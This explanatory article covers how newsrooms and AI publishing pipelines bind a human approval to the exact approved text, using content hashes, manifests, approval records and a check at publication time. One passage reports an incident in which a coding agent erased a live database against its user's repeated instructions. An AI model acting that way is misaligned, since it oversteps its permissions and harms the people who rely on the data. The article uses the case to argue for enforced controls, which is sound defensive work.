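# Human approval as the final gate on AI-generated publications

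## How a final human approval works and where it can fail

In human approval of AI-generated publications, an AI system drafts an article, report or research paper, and a person must accept it before software publishes it. Newsrooms often write this requirement into their rules. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of four Norwegian newsrooms (including Dagbladet, VG and TV2) during the 2025 parliamentary election, found that all four had guidelines requiring a human to approve AI-generated content before publication. The guidelines also required staff to mark any exception clearly.

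Carrying out the rule takes several programs and usually more than one person. At any handover between them, the text to be published can end up different from the text that was approved.

### From draft to publication

Drafting usually takes several steps. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles. The system reduces its source articles to a compact set of evidence, makes a plan, and writes a draft from the plan. If the draft seems to have too few citations, a second pass revises it. A last step audits the citations and produces the final article. The text may therefore have existed in two or three versions before any person sees it. Each version is a **revision**, one saved state of a document, and any change, even removing a comma, makes a new revision.

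Checks follow the drafting or run alongside it. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a person first approves an outline and the AI then generates everything else. The pipeline's rules forbid unverified links and invented tools. A style filter looks for 24 known failure patterns of machine prose, and each piece has its own checklist. A further nine-item checklist covers the whole pipeline before anything reaches a second human gate. The material submitted there includes a main page, four to seven subpages, promotional copy for several accounts, and message templates. Together these make up the package, which is everything that appears together, including the captions, links and byline. The evaluation record is the stored result of the checks, and it should name the revision they examined.

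Then a person reads the revision and decides whether to approve it. An **approval record** should show who approved which exact revision, for what purpose and when. A system can identify the revision unambiguously by its **content hash**, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the revision's exact bytes, so changing one byte changes the fingerprint.

Publishing is the last step, and often nobody is watching when a scheduled job fetches the text and puts it on the website. A carefully designed system runs a **publication check** at that point, a software test that the approval record matches what is about to be published, but many systems have no such test.

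### Revision 7 and revision 8

Suppose an AI writes an article about a medical trial. Revision 7 gives the treatment's effect as a 12% cut in relapses. The article passes automated checks, and an editor confirms the figure against the trial report and approves the article at 10:02. An automatic copy-editing program is still running, and at 10:05 it saves revision 8, which gives the figure as 21%. At 10:06 the publishing job starts and takes revision 8 because it is set to use the latest revision.

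| Time | Event | Latest revision | Figure in the text | Status field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10:02 | Automated checks run, editor reads | 7 | 12% | in review |
| 10:02 | Editor approves | 7 | 12% | approved |
| 10:05 | Copy-editing program saves a change | 8 | 21% | approved |
| 10:06 | Publishing job takes the latest revision | 8 | 21% | approved |

Readers get a false medical claim that carries an editor's approval, even though the editor made no mistake. Swapped digits are a crude example. A copy-edit that drops "in mice" or changes "may reduce" to "reduces" would be just as harmful and would look like good editing.

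A false statement can get past human approval in two ways. The reviewer can misjudge the text, or the software can use the reviewer's correct judgement of one text to publish another. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, make the same distinction for answers written by language models, where the approver is also a model.

Neither failure implies the other. If the trial in the example had really found 21%, the editor would have been wrong at 10:02, the copy-editing program would have corrected the article by accident, and readers would have got a true figure that nobody had approved. An organisation that checked only the published article would conclude that its approval process worked.

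Fixing one failure also doesn't fix the other. Alpay and Alpay proved that when an approval names the exact content, passing off a different text under it is as hard as finding two texts with the same content hash. The proof assumes that whoever issues the approvals is trustworthy, but not that the checker is accurate. The largest version of the checker they tested accepted 291 of the 302 answers that human annotators had marked as containing unsupported statements, and exact matching would not have stopped any of those 291 from being published.

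They also measured what happens when an old approval carries over to a new text. A small model answered 100 questions, the checker approved 65 of the answers, and a larger model then revised them, changing 28 of the 65. Publishing the revised answers under the original approvals gave 24 answers that didn't match the human reference answer, compared with 12 when publishing the versions the checker had approved. The scoring was strict, and some answers marked wrong were correct but had extra words. On a measure that gives partial credit, the full sets of original and revised answers scored almost the same. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that late revision makes text worse, but it does show that a revision meant as an improvement can introduce errors that the earlier approval didn't cover.

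Both failures have happened in ordinary publishing. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, records that the New York Times printed an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Nothing in the paper's account suggests that the text changed after anyone approved it. The reporter had failed to check the quotation, which makes this a failure of judgement.

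The other failure occurred at the *Journal of Human Evolution*, where nearly the whole editorial board resigned in December 2024. In their statement, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Evolution journal editors resign en masse to protest Elsevier changes* (2024), the editors complained that production had removed the capitals from proper nouns and the italics from species names in papers they had already formatted and accepted. They blamed AI and said the errors took six months to fix. The publisher, Elsevier, replied in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations* (2025) that it used no AI in production and that a trial workflow had introduced the errors. On either account, a later step altered text that the responsible people had already accepted.

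### Time of check to time of use

Programmers call the problem between 10:02 and 10:06 "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A program checks that a condition holds and then acts on it, but something else changes the condition in between. This can happen only if the check and the action are separate steps and another person or program can write during the gap. In the example, the gap is four minutes and a copy-editing program has permission to save.

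The gap between approval and publication can be much longer than four minutes. If an editor approves a report on Friday for release on Monday, every program and colleague with access can change it over the weekend. Shortening the gap makes unapproved changes less likely, but a system that runs constantly will still publish one occasionally.

Amazon's cloud business had a failure of this kind in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of a program were applying updated address plans for a large database service. Each copy checked once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in place. One copy was unusually delayed, and in the meantime another applied a much newer plan. The delayed copy's check was now out of date, but it went ahead and overwrote the new plan with its old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan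 as obsolete, which removed every address for the service in that region. The disruption to Amazon's customers lasted more than 14 hours. Here an old version replaced a new one, whereas in the article a new version replaces an old one, but in both cases a program acted on a check without confirming that its result still held.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines this weakness in AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools. One of its countermeasures rewrites a user's instructions so that the agent either checks and acts in a single step or confirms the current state immediately before acting. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents, applies the same idea to human approval: "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." If the state has changed since the person reviewed it, the program should stop and request approval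 again.

### Why a status of "approved" does not close the gap

Having the publishing job check the article's status at 10:06 and refuse anything unapproved would not prevent the error in the example. The job would find the status "approved" and publish 21%. The editor approved only revision 7, but the status field applies to the whole document and doesn't record which revision was approved.

What gets published after approval depends on settings that the approver may never have seen. According to the documentation of Netlify, a web-hosting company, scheduled publishing includes all of a document's pending changes, even those made after scheduling, and goes ahead even if the content fails validation checks. Stonly's *Scheduling guides* also describes a system that always publishes the latest version of a help article, whereas Wagtail's *Scheduled publishing* describes one that schedules a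 particular revision. The Australian state of Victoria has let the approver choose, since an earlier version of Digital Vic's publishing guide offers both "Latest revision" and a specific revision number. With the same editor's approval, the first option publishes revision 8 of an article and the second can publish revision 7.

The products are designed to publish the latest version, which is probably what everyone wants for a help page that staff correct all day. This becomes dangerous once an organisation tells its readers or its regulator that a person approved the published text.

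Resetting the status to "in review" whenever anyone saves a change helps a lot, and Google does something similar in Drive, its file-storage service. If someone edits a file while approval is under way, all reviewers must approve the new changes. Once approval is complete, people can unlock the file and edit it, but the completed approvals stay attached to the previous version, so Drive still records which text was approved. A separate publishing program that checks only whether the file has an approval, and then fetches the current text, ignores that record and can publish unapproved edits. Resetting also works only if every way of changing the document triggers it, and someone is likely to exempt a "trusted" tool such as an automatic copy-editor. Even without exemptions, a change can be saved after the program reads the status but before it fetches the text.

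The sturdier fix is to record the approved revision's content hash with the approval and check it before publication. At 10:06 the program computes the hash of revision 8, finds that it differs from the one in the approval record, and refuses to publish. It can then send revision 8 back to the editor or publish revision 7.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents at a company that sells an AI design product. After code there changed following an approval, the team required every consequential approval to name an exact version. When a new change later arrived after approval, the workflow voided both the approval and the earlier test results. This was observed once, at one company, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a small race condition remains between reading the state and writing the result.

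*ZeroGate* (2026) applies the design to documents. A team finishes a report before its release time. An approval service then reviews the exact request, including the file, its destination and the account that will post it, and signs a single-use pass. At release, a gate checks the request against the pass. In its developers' own test, 4,800 files went through and the stored bytes matched the approved content. This is good evidence that the system can publish exactly what was approved, but the test did not measure the quality of the review.

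### Why a person stands at the last step

Most steps in an AI publishing pipeline run without human approval, as they should. UT Austin's slides sort actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo them. Reading a log or making a local edit needs no approval, but a person must approve the exact action before an email is sent or grades are published. By the same criteria, publishing an article also needs this approval.

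Publication is hard to undo because other people already have the text. The New York Times corrected the Poilievre quotation more than two weeks after printing it. In *Regret* (2025), the editor of the Pakistani newspaper Dawn acknowledged that a report on car sales had been published with leftover text from an AI editing tool. Staff later removed that text from the digital version, but they could not remove it from printed copies. Copies on other people's websites are almost as hard to correct. Tobitt describes a column with an invented author that was part of an influence operation run from Iran. One Florida newspaper took the column down, but what appeared to be the same column stayed live at another.

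The second reason is that a person has to answer for a published claim, because a program cannot. *The GenAI Catch-22* reports that Dagbladet's AI manager said reporters must know the story they put into the AI and carefully review everything that comes out. The New York Times likewise made its reporter responsible for checking.

There are serious reasons not to rely so heavily on final approval. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that a reviewer can check the sources an AI found but not the relevant ones it never retrieved. When the AI adapts one article for many audiences, approving the original does not show that the adaptations are reliable. Some left out essential information even when the AI was explicitly instructed to preserve the meaning, and no editor is going to read a thousand versions. The paper concludes that the people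 who require AI use, configure the systems and set the conditions of review must also be held accountable.

The Norwegian interviews partly support this. The managers at Dagbladet and VG wanted to keep editorial control intact, but also said their organisations needed to tolerate more errors from AI. It is not obvious how a reporter should act on both.

One response is to add earlier gates. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* includes a step for approving the outline. Pang and colleagues require human authorisation for the plan and the test release, and keep the production release under human control. Early gates stop a bad idea before anyone spends effort on it, which leaves less for the last reviewer to catch. They cannot replace that reviewer, because errors such as a wrong figure for relapses can enter the text after the outline is approved.

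The argument about accountability is harder to answer, and the example supports it. The editor approved an article that said 12%, but the published version said 21% because other people had let a copy-editing program run after approval and had set the publishing job to take the latest revision. If the organisation holds only the editor responsible for the error, it disciplines the person who read the article correctly and leaves both settings unchanged.

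## Fixing the exact text that is evaluated and reviewed

Comparing hashes at 10:06 works only if revision 7 is one fixed sequence of bytes. Many publishing systems instead store an article as a set of database fields, which different programs write out differently. So before anyone evaluates or reads the article, the system has to write out a copy in one standard form, compute its hash, and store that copy where no program can alter it.

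### One standard form

Many systems export an article as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. One program may put the headline before the byline and another after it. Both files contain the same article, but their bytes differ, so their hashes do too. The publication check would then block an article that nobody had changed, and editors who see enough of these false alarms will probably ask for a way to override the check.

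*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a standard form for JSON that prevents this. A program following it removes the spaces and line breaks between elements, sorts the field names at every level, and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes. It leaves lists in their original order, which matters for paragraphs and authors. The scheme also forbids duplicate field names. Without that rule, the reviewer of an article with two headline fields could see one headline while readers see the other.

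The scheme writes every number in one standard form, so 4.50 becomes 4.5, and it rounds very long numbers. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing a number as text if it needs more precision. A publisher should probably do that with every figure readers will see, because they may take 4.50% as a more precise measurement than 4.5%.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, poses a harder problem because it allows two encodings of many accented letters. If the trial's lead investigator is called René, for example, the é can be encoded either way.

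| How the program stores "é" | Bytes of "René" in UTF-8 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 52 65 6e **c3 a9** | 5 bytes |
| A plain "e" followed by a combining accent | 52 65 6e **65 cc 81** | 6 bytes |

The two names look identical on a screen, but SHA-256, a widely used hash function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits, gives unrelated results for them. An editor could compare two copies of the article letter by letter, find no difference, and still see the publication check fail. Ordinary software can cause this mismatch. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ page *Normalization*, the file browser on Apple's computers still splits accented letters in file names. A program that builds a caption from an image's file name could therefore put the six-byte René into an article that otherwise uses the five-byte one.

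The fix is to convert all text to one of the forms in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). Normalization Form C (NFC) is best for general text. To produce it, a program splits every accented letter into its parts, puts the accents in a fixed order, and then rejoins the parts wherever a suitable single character exists. Both versions of René become the same five bytes. Publishers should not use two other forms, NFKC and NFKD, on articles because they also remove formatting such as superscripts, which would turn "10⁵ cells" into "105 cells".

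The program should assemble a text before normalising it, because joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised. Normalisation also has to come before the JSON scheme, which leaves Unicode text unchanged. The system should save the normalised text as the revision that everyone then uses. If it normalised the text only while computing the hash, two different files could share a hash, and the approval would no longer identify exact bytes.

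A hash can reveal that a text has changed but can't restore the original. If the copy-editing program overwrites revision 7 with revision 8, the publication check will stop revision 8, but the approved article will be lost. The store should therefore let programs add files but never overwrite them. Many systems use the hash as the file's name, so a changed text gets a new name. The stored hash also needs protection, because anyone who can replace both the text and its hash can hide the change.

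### Everything the reader will see

A hash of the body text leaves much of the page unprotected. The body could correctly report a 12% cut in relapses while the headline calls the treatment a cure. To cover the whole package, the system writes a **manifest**, which lists every file and its hash. A manifest for revision 7 might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Part of the package | Hash | A change that a hash of the body text would miss |
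|---|---|---|
| Body text | 8c1f… | None |
| Headline and byline | 27ab… | A reporter's name replaces "AI-generated" |
| Chart | e90d… | The vertical axis no longer starts at zero |
| Captions | 51c7… | The labels for treatment and placebo change places |
| Data table | b3e2… | 12 becomes 21 |
| Link targets | 06f4… | "Trial report" leads to the manufacturer's advertisement |
| Page template | d87a… | A new layout hides the correction notice |

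The system also puts the manifest into standard form and hashes it. If one pixel of the chart changes, the chart's hash changes, and so does the manifest's. A reviewer can then approve the entire package by citing a single 64-digit value, while the individual hashes show which part changed. The manifest must also record each file's role. If it held only an unordered set of hashes, a program could swap two charts without changing the set.

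Hashing a link covers only the address, not the page it leads to, so the system should keep a copy of each cited source. An image loaded from another website can also change at any time, so the publisher has to copy it into the package.

Some parts of a web page, such as advertisements and lists of popular stories, can't be frozen, so the manifest should list them as exclusions. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that writes standards for recording the history of media files, permits exclusions in its own hashes. C2PA (2026) gives image rotation data as an example of something a program might skip, though changing that data could turn a chart upside down. The hash check won't detect later changes to excluded parts, so the list should be short and the reviewer should see it.

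### Reviewing a page made from the frozen files

Reviewers read a page that software builds from the files. If the preview button loads the latest revision from the database, an editor can read one revision while the system records the hash of another. To prevent this, the review screen has to fetch every file by its hash in the manifest and build the page with the frozen template.

Even then, the page on the reviewer's screen may differ from the one readers get. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes Schema Docs, a document-exchange product in which real files exposed several such differences. Stored spreadsheet values could differ from their displayed meaning, and images could exist in the system but be unreachable for the recipient. The product now tests for both. An editor's browser could similarly show an old copy of a chart, so the preview should load only what is in the package.

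Text can also contain invisible characters. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is a software library that uses them to encode a whole provenance record at the end of a plain text. This use is legitimate, but it shows how much a file can hold without any visible sign, so review software should point out such characters.

If a program adds the invisible record after approval, the text looks the same to readers, but its bytes have changed, so the publication check fails. On a web page, the publisher can avoid this by using another method in Encypher's library, which links to a record stored elsewhere. The link must be in the page before the system freezes it.

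Some pipelines generate the final prose only after the last human review. Auto-Lorebook's *Architecture overview* describes a tool that turns transcripts into a wiki. A person approves each extracted fact, and software confirms that the supporting passage appears word for word in the transcript. A language model then writes the page from the approved facts, and no human approval is required after that. This may be a sensible use of a reviewer's time for a wiki, but a newspaper using this process could truthfully say only that a person had approved the facts used to write an article, not the article itself.

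### Evaluation records

A good score for revision 7 is no evidence about revision 8. If an edit changes a figure from 12% to 21%, the earlier evaluation covers only the 12% claim. The evaluation record therefore has to identify its revision by hash.

The in-toto framework, which is used to record how people and programs build software, already has a format for this. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a record with a subject, a type and further details. The subject is one or more files, each identified by its hash. For the trial article, the subject would be revision 7's manifest, identified by its hash, the type would be a check of claims against sources, and the details would include the result.

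The details should also identify everything else that could have changed the result:

- the checking model's exact version and its instructions, since another version may reach a different verdict on the same text
- the version of the rubric, meaning the written criteria the checker applied
- the hash of the source snapshot, the stored copy of the trial report that the checker used

Without these, an editor who finds a surprising pass mark can't tell whether the checker made a mistake or used an older copy of the trial report. It also helps to record whether the checker fetched the source live or used a stored copy. Liu found that missing labels of this kind and specifications that changed without a new version number contributed to another system's failures.

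In the in-toto format, programs match subjects purely by hash and file names are optional, so the package manifest still has to supply each file's role. If a record gives several kinds of hash for one file, a match on any one is enough. A publisher that accepted MD5, an old hash function for which people can deliberately create two files with the same hash, would therefore lose the protection of a SHA-256 hash listed beside it.

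In Auto-Lorebook, each generated file carries the SHA-256 hashes of its inputs, so the tool can detect that an input has changed. Depending on the file, it then refuses to continue, issues a warning, or only keeps the information for a later audit. A publisher should always refuse to continue if the article has changed.

Identifying files separately also avoids some repeated work. If revision 8 changes only a caption, an earlier check of the data table still applies because the table's hash is the same. But any check that the caption matches the table has to run again.

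### When every file passes and the package is wrong

Liu's July 2026 paper centres on a release from DRSS, an automated system for producing research reports, in which that kind of agreement failed. The release's ledger, which recorded how the subject had performed on each criterion, supported a score of 60 points and a failed certificate, but the report in the same package gave 100 points and a "Gold Path". The release had passed every automated test and the checks of file structure and documentation. DRSS's consistency audit also missed the contradiction.

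The causes had built up over time. The system linked criteria, findings and certificates by their position in a list or by matching bits of text, instead of by permanent identifiers. Several components summarised the same facts separately. The program that checked the release shared code and assumptions with the program that generated it, so the same error could appear in both and look like agreement. The tests checked individual functions but never opened the final report and manifest together.

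Liu recorded two related problems in DRSS. A package with no completed dossiers and four known gaps received a 100-point rating. A report also changed after its manifest had recorded its hash, so the hash matched a version that no longer existed.

Liu proposes treating a release as a graph, in which the files, approvals and policies are points and the lines between them are relations such as "supports" or "summarizes". Each file has its own test, C, and each required relation has a test, R. A release G conforms only if all of them pass and the package is in a publishable state:

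ReleaseConform(G) = C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₖ ∧ Publishable(G)

The symbol ∧ means "and". In the DRSS release, every C passed but an R failed. This one case proves that sound files don't guarantee a sound package, but it can't show how often this happens.

To catch the contradiction, a separate program would calculate the result from the ledger and the scoring policy, then compare it with the report. It would get 60 points and a fail, find 100 points and "Gold" in the report, and block the package. A high quality score could not unblock it, because Liu requires certain conditions to be met before quality is considered. The organisation could still publish the ledger and the failed certificate as a smaller package with a new manifest.

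A release moves through five states in Liu's design:

1. **Building:** programs are still creating and changing the files.
2. **Validated:** the files and the relations between them have passed their tests.
3. **Frozen:** the files may no longer change, and the system hashes and signs them.
4. **Verified:** a read-only check has confirmed that the files match the manifest.
5. **Published:** the complete package becomes available to readers in one step, so nobody receives half of it.

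Any change after freezing sends the release back to building and cancels approvals whose hashes no longer match. Human review fits best after freezing, when the reviewer can read the files that will be published. Because validation comes before freezing, a file could change between the two. The validator should record the hash of each file it reads so the system can compare those hashes with the frozen ones.

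The evidence for the design is thin. Liu built or co-developed all three systems in the paper within one research programme and reconstructed some of the incidents from development logs, and nobody outside the programme has replicated the work. The paper doesn't compare the design with simpler checks, so nobody knows how many more errors the full design would catch or how many good releases it would block. Liu plans to test the design on 40 to 60 separate failures, keeping at least a fifth of them hidden during development, and on a system from outside the programme.

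The design can also detect only faults that someone has defined, and only if the validator works. An early version of Liu's program for putting data into standard form accepted a broken Unicode character until a targeted test exposed the bug. Rundgren and colleagues require a program to stop with an error when its input contains such a character.

### What C2PA and in-toto establish

C2PA's Content Credentials are the best-known attempt to attach this kind of record to published media. Each credential consists of assertions, which are statements about the file such as "created" or "edited", a claim that gathers them together, and a digital signature that makes later tampering detectable (C2PA, 2025). Every credential must include a "hard binding", a hash that ties it to the file. A trusted outside service can add a timestamp to show that this exact file existed at a given moment. C2PA has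 supported collections of files since 2023, and version 2.3 of its specification added support for plain text.

A valid credential therefore shows that the file, apart from any excluded parts, hasn't changed since someone signed it. If the publishing job in the trial example signs the article at 10:06, the credential will be valid but will belong to revision 8, which has the wrong figure. For the credential to help against substituted text, the system would have to sign revision 7 when the editor approves it and check for that particular credential before publishing.

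The credential also doesn't show that a person vouches for the text. Under the current specification, the signer is hardware or software. C2PA places information entered by a person among the "gathered" assertions, which are part of the claim but not attributed to the signer. An editor could attach a note to the article this way, saying that the figures match the trial report, but the signature would prove only that nobody had altered the note.

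C2PA states that credentials do not establish whether the recorded information is true. Its specification gives the example of a photograph with a location in its ordinary metadata. The hard binding can cover that location, so nobody can alter it unnoticed, but the signer takes no responsibility for its accuracy. A hard binding would protect a false figure in an article in the same way.

The same limit applies to in-toto. The download page for Encypher's library includes an in-toto statement, which links the file's SHA-256 hash to the automated process that published it. A user can confirm that the file came from that process, but would have to test the code to see whether it works. An evaluation record in this format would likewise prove which revision a checker had passed, but not whether the checker was right to pass it. For example, the checker that Alpay and Alpay tested accepted some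 unsupported answers, and it could have issued a valid record for each of them.

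## The approval record and the check at the moment of publication

A person has to give permission to publish, even when the evaluation record shows a pass. Software can act on that permission only if the approval record is precise enough to compare with what the publishing job is about to do. A "looks good" comment under a draft is too vague, because a program can't tell which revision the editor meant or what the editor was agreeing to.

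### What the record contains

The approval record that Pang and colleagues designed for coding agents has seven fields: the person approving, the action, the target, the version, the scope, the time of issue, and whether anyone has used the approval. UT Austin's slides add an expiry time. A record with all eight fields for revision 7 of the trial article might look like this (the hash is invented).

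| Field | Value for revision 7 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The health editor | Nobody can check whether this person was entitled to approve |
| Action | Publish | Permission to send the article to a lawyer passes for permission to publish it |
| Target | Trial article, public website | The article also goes out as an email alert |
| Content hash | 4b9e… | Revision 8 appears under the approval of revision 7 |
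| Scope | Whole package, English edition | Approval of one chart releases the whole article |
| Time | 10:02 | Nobody can tell whether the approval came before or after a source issued a correction |
| Expiry | 10:17 | A forgotten job publishes the article months later |
| Used | No | A repeated job republishes an article that the newsroom has withdrawn |

The last field covers a case that the content hash can't. Suppose the newsroom publishes revision 7 and takes it down an hour later because the trial's investigators have retracted their results. A publishing job that seemed to have failed then runs again. The text still matches the approval, so if the approval hasn't expired, only a mark showing that it has already been used will stop the job. UT Austin's design puts a random number in each approval and accepts that number only once.

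An approval's scope is easy to set too wide. Liu splits scope into how far a decision reaches and how much material it releases, and lets an approval authorise an action only if the action falls within both limits. A statistician who approves the trial's chart has approved one file, and the system can't treat that as permission to publish the article. According to Optimizely's *Content approvals*, the documentation of a commercial publishing system, each approval applies to one version in one language, so approving the English text doesn't release an AI translation that nobody has read.

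A system can also protect several fields with one hash. In UT Austin's example, an agent prepares a request to open a make-up quiz. The request lists the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. The teacher's approval contains a hash of the entire request, so if the agent later adds a second student, the approval fails even though the questions haven't changed. For an article, the request could include the destination and publication time as well as the manifest's hash.

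### When an approval is valid

Pang and colleagues give the condition in symbols:

valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

Here r is the approval record, G is the state of the work when the program checks it, H(G) is the exact current version, and ¬ means "not". An approval is valid only if all of these hold:

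- The person who gave it is on the list of approvers.
- It is for this piece of work and this destination.
- It is for the current version.
- Its scope includes the requested action.
- Nobody has used it.
- It has not expired, and no later event has cancelled it.

A publisher has to decide what "current version" means for an article. In Pang and colleagues' system, it is the newest version of the code, so any later change voids the approval. Under that rule, saving revision 8 of an article cancels the approval of revision 7, and nothing can be published until the editor acts. The publisher could instead define H(G) as the revision the job is about to publish, which would leave revision 7 publishable. That is convenient if a copy-editing program made the change, but if a reporter saved revision 8 to correct a wrong figure, the job would publish the error. The strict rule is the better default,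 since the editor usually only has to take another quick look.

The last condition, fresh(r, G), is the least specific, because each organisation must choose its own time limits and which events cancel an approval. Pang and colleagues' record holds the time of issue but no expiry time, so the limit has to come from a rule stored elsewhere. If someone later lengthens that limit, approvals that had lapsed could become valid again. Writing the expiry time into each record, as UT Austin does, avoids this.

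### The publication check

A publishing program can apply the condition in these steps:

1. Copy the package to a place where no other program can change it, and compute the manifest's hash from that copy.
2. Find the approval record for this article and destination. If there is none, stop.
3. Confirm that the record is genuine and that the approver was entitled to give it.
4. Compare the hash in the record with the hash from step 1.
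5. Confirm that the record's action, target and scope cover what is about to happen.
6. Confirm that the approval is still in date and that nobody has used or withdrawn it.
7. Confirm that every required evaluation has a passing record for the same hash.
8. Mark the approval as used and publish the copy from step 1, as a single operation where the system allows it.
9. Fetch the public page, compare it with the approved package, and store the result.

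Any failure in steps 3 to 7 stops publication. In step 8 the program must publish the copy it has just checked, without fetching the article from the database again.

Pang and colleagues added a step similar to step 9 after their deployment service once accepted a request before the running software had changed. The "accepted" message therefore didn't show that the new version was live. A website can likewise report success while readers still get an old copy of the page.

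At 10:06 the publishing job in the trial example picks up revision 8. The check compares it with the editor's approval from 10:02.

| Condition | Approval record | Publishing job at 10:06 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Health editor | Still entitled to approve | Pass |
| Target | Trial article, public website | Same | Pass |
| Content hash | 4b9e… (revision 7) | c603… (revision 8) | **Fail** |
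| Action and scope | Publish whole package, English edition | Same | Pass |
| Used | No | No | Pass |
| Expiry | 10:17 | 10:06 | Pass |

Five of the six conditions hold, and the program refuses to publish.

An editor on deadline who sees only "approval invalid" may simply click "approve" again. UT Austin's slides recommend that a refusal include the reason, the current state, and a prepared request for the next decision. Here the message could show that the copy-editing program changed one figure from 12% to 21% at 10:05. The editor would probably spot the error in seconds. The slides also forbid treating an approver's unavailability as permission to go ahead.

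These rules have to be in code that the AI can't bypass. UT Austin describes an incident from July 2025 in which an agent on Replit, a programming platform, erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, but the freeze existed only in its instructions, and it had a credential that worked on the live system. Similarly, a drafting agent that is told to wait for approval can still publish without it if it has direct publishing access.

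### How version checks worked at one company

Pang and colleagues report on version checks at MewDesign, the AI design company where they all work. Its coding agents coordinate through GitHub, a service where programmers store code and discuss changes. The team audited fixed-format comments that the system created over about two and a half days in July 2026 and found 50 across 26 work items: 14 plans, 17 records of work phases or reservations, 7 reviews, 5 version locks and 7 records of test evidence.

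A version lock ties a proposed change to one exact version of the code before a test release. Of the five locked changes, three went on to test releases, and the team confirmed from the running software that each had taken effect. The other two stopped before anyone merged them, which shows that a lock didn't guarantee a test release. Pang and colleagues don't treat three out of five as a success rate, because the tasks varied and were not a representative sample.

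The most detailed case began with a plan posted at 05:17. At 05:59 someone replied with the required approval phrase and some additional text, and the system did not accept it. The building agent could start only after an exact reply came at 08:03. Requiring an exact match added a delay of about two hours, but extra words often contain a condition, as in "approved, but fix the caption", and a program that only searches for "approved" would miss it.

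At 13:52 a person approved one specific version for testing, and by 14:16 the team had confirmed that it was running properly. At 14:59 a further review produced a new version of the code, and the workflow voided the lock, the approval and the test results. An agent opened a replacement change at 15:01. When the reviewing agent inspected it at 15:56, the automated test results were still for an earlier state of the code, so the agent stopped instead of counting them as passes. A person controlled the later merge.

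The checks worked as intended, but one episode isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. A system that missed half of all outdated approvals would still have an even chance of catching this one. The material is also software from the authors' own company, the system's main designer carried out the audit, and the original records are private. Nobody tested whether an agent could get around the checks. The study shows that a small team can run version checks on real work, but not how reliably those checks would protect a newsroom.

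### The decisions a reviewer can record

So far the reviewer has either approved a revision or not. Many systems offer more choices. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, describe a system for writing scientific papers with AI, in which the person responsible for the manuscript reviews each section and chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Approve:** the section joins the working manuscript.
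- **Approve with minor edits:** the section is acceptable apart from small changes.
- **Revise and resubmit:** the section goes back for redrafting.
- **Reject:** the system removes the section or requires a new outline.

Jha and colleagues spell out what happens after the first, third and fourth outcomes, but not after "approve with minor edits". They don't specify who makes the edits, or whether the owner must see the edited section before it moves on. Their general rules for revisions partly address this. A revision fails if it alters the meaning of a result, and the system must repeat its evidence checks on any new figure or comparison. In the current version, these controls depend on instructions to the language model and on the owner's own review, with no separate program to enforce them.

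Reviewers also need a way to decline to decide. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for recording work that people and AI agents share, with "abstain" and "escalate" as options alongside approval and rejection. An editor who can't judge the trial's statistics could then pass the article to someone who can. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", the editor has to pick one without being able to judge the statistics, and a later reader of the record won't know that.

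CHAP also has an "override", in which the reviewer changes the AI's draft and approves the changed text. The record keeps the original, the exact changes, the result and the reviewer's reason. An optional field shows whether the reviewer only improved the wording or replaced the decision. In one of Shahid and colleagues' invented examples, a law partner raises a contract's liability cap from 12 months of fees to 24, which counts as a new decision. Changing "reduces relapses" to "does not reduce relapses" in the trial article would also count as a new decision, though it adds only two words.

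### "Fine once the figure is corrected"

Suppose the editor sees revision 8 and writes, "Fine once the figure is corrected." This conditional approval applies to a text that does not exist yet and so has no hash. If the system records it as approval of revision 8, the article can be published with the wrong figure, and if the system records it as approval of the article in general, any later revision can be published. A publisher can handle the comment in three ways.

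#### Treat it as a rejection

The simplest option is to treat the comment as a rejection. Optimizely's reviewers can only approve or reject a version, and a rejected version returns to the editor who prepared it, who can change it and resubmit it. Nothing is published until a reviewer has approved the finished text.

Correcting one wrong digit in a 60-page report then requires another round of review, which may seem excessive. Some reviewers will avoid it by approving the report and asking a colleague to fix the digit afterwards, which recreates the original problem. The second round should therefore be quick. Checking a corrected figure takes little time if the review screen shows exactly what changed since the reviewer's last reading.

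#### Allow one listed edit and verify the difference

The reviewer could instead specify the exact correction, such as replacing "21%" with "12%" in the second paragraph of revision 8. An ordinary program can make that replacement, save the result as revision 9 and compute its hash immediately. The editor then approves revision 9 unconditionally, because the corrected text already exists. CHAP's override works much like this. This approach is probably the best option for a wrong digit or a misspelt name.

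An edit can change the paragraph exactly as intended and still leave 21% in the headline or chart, so the checks that compare these parts have to run again.

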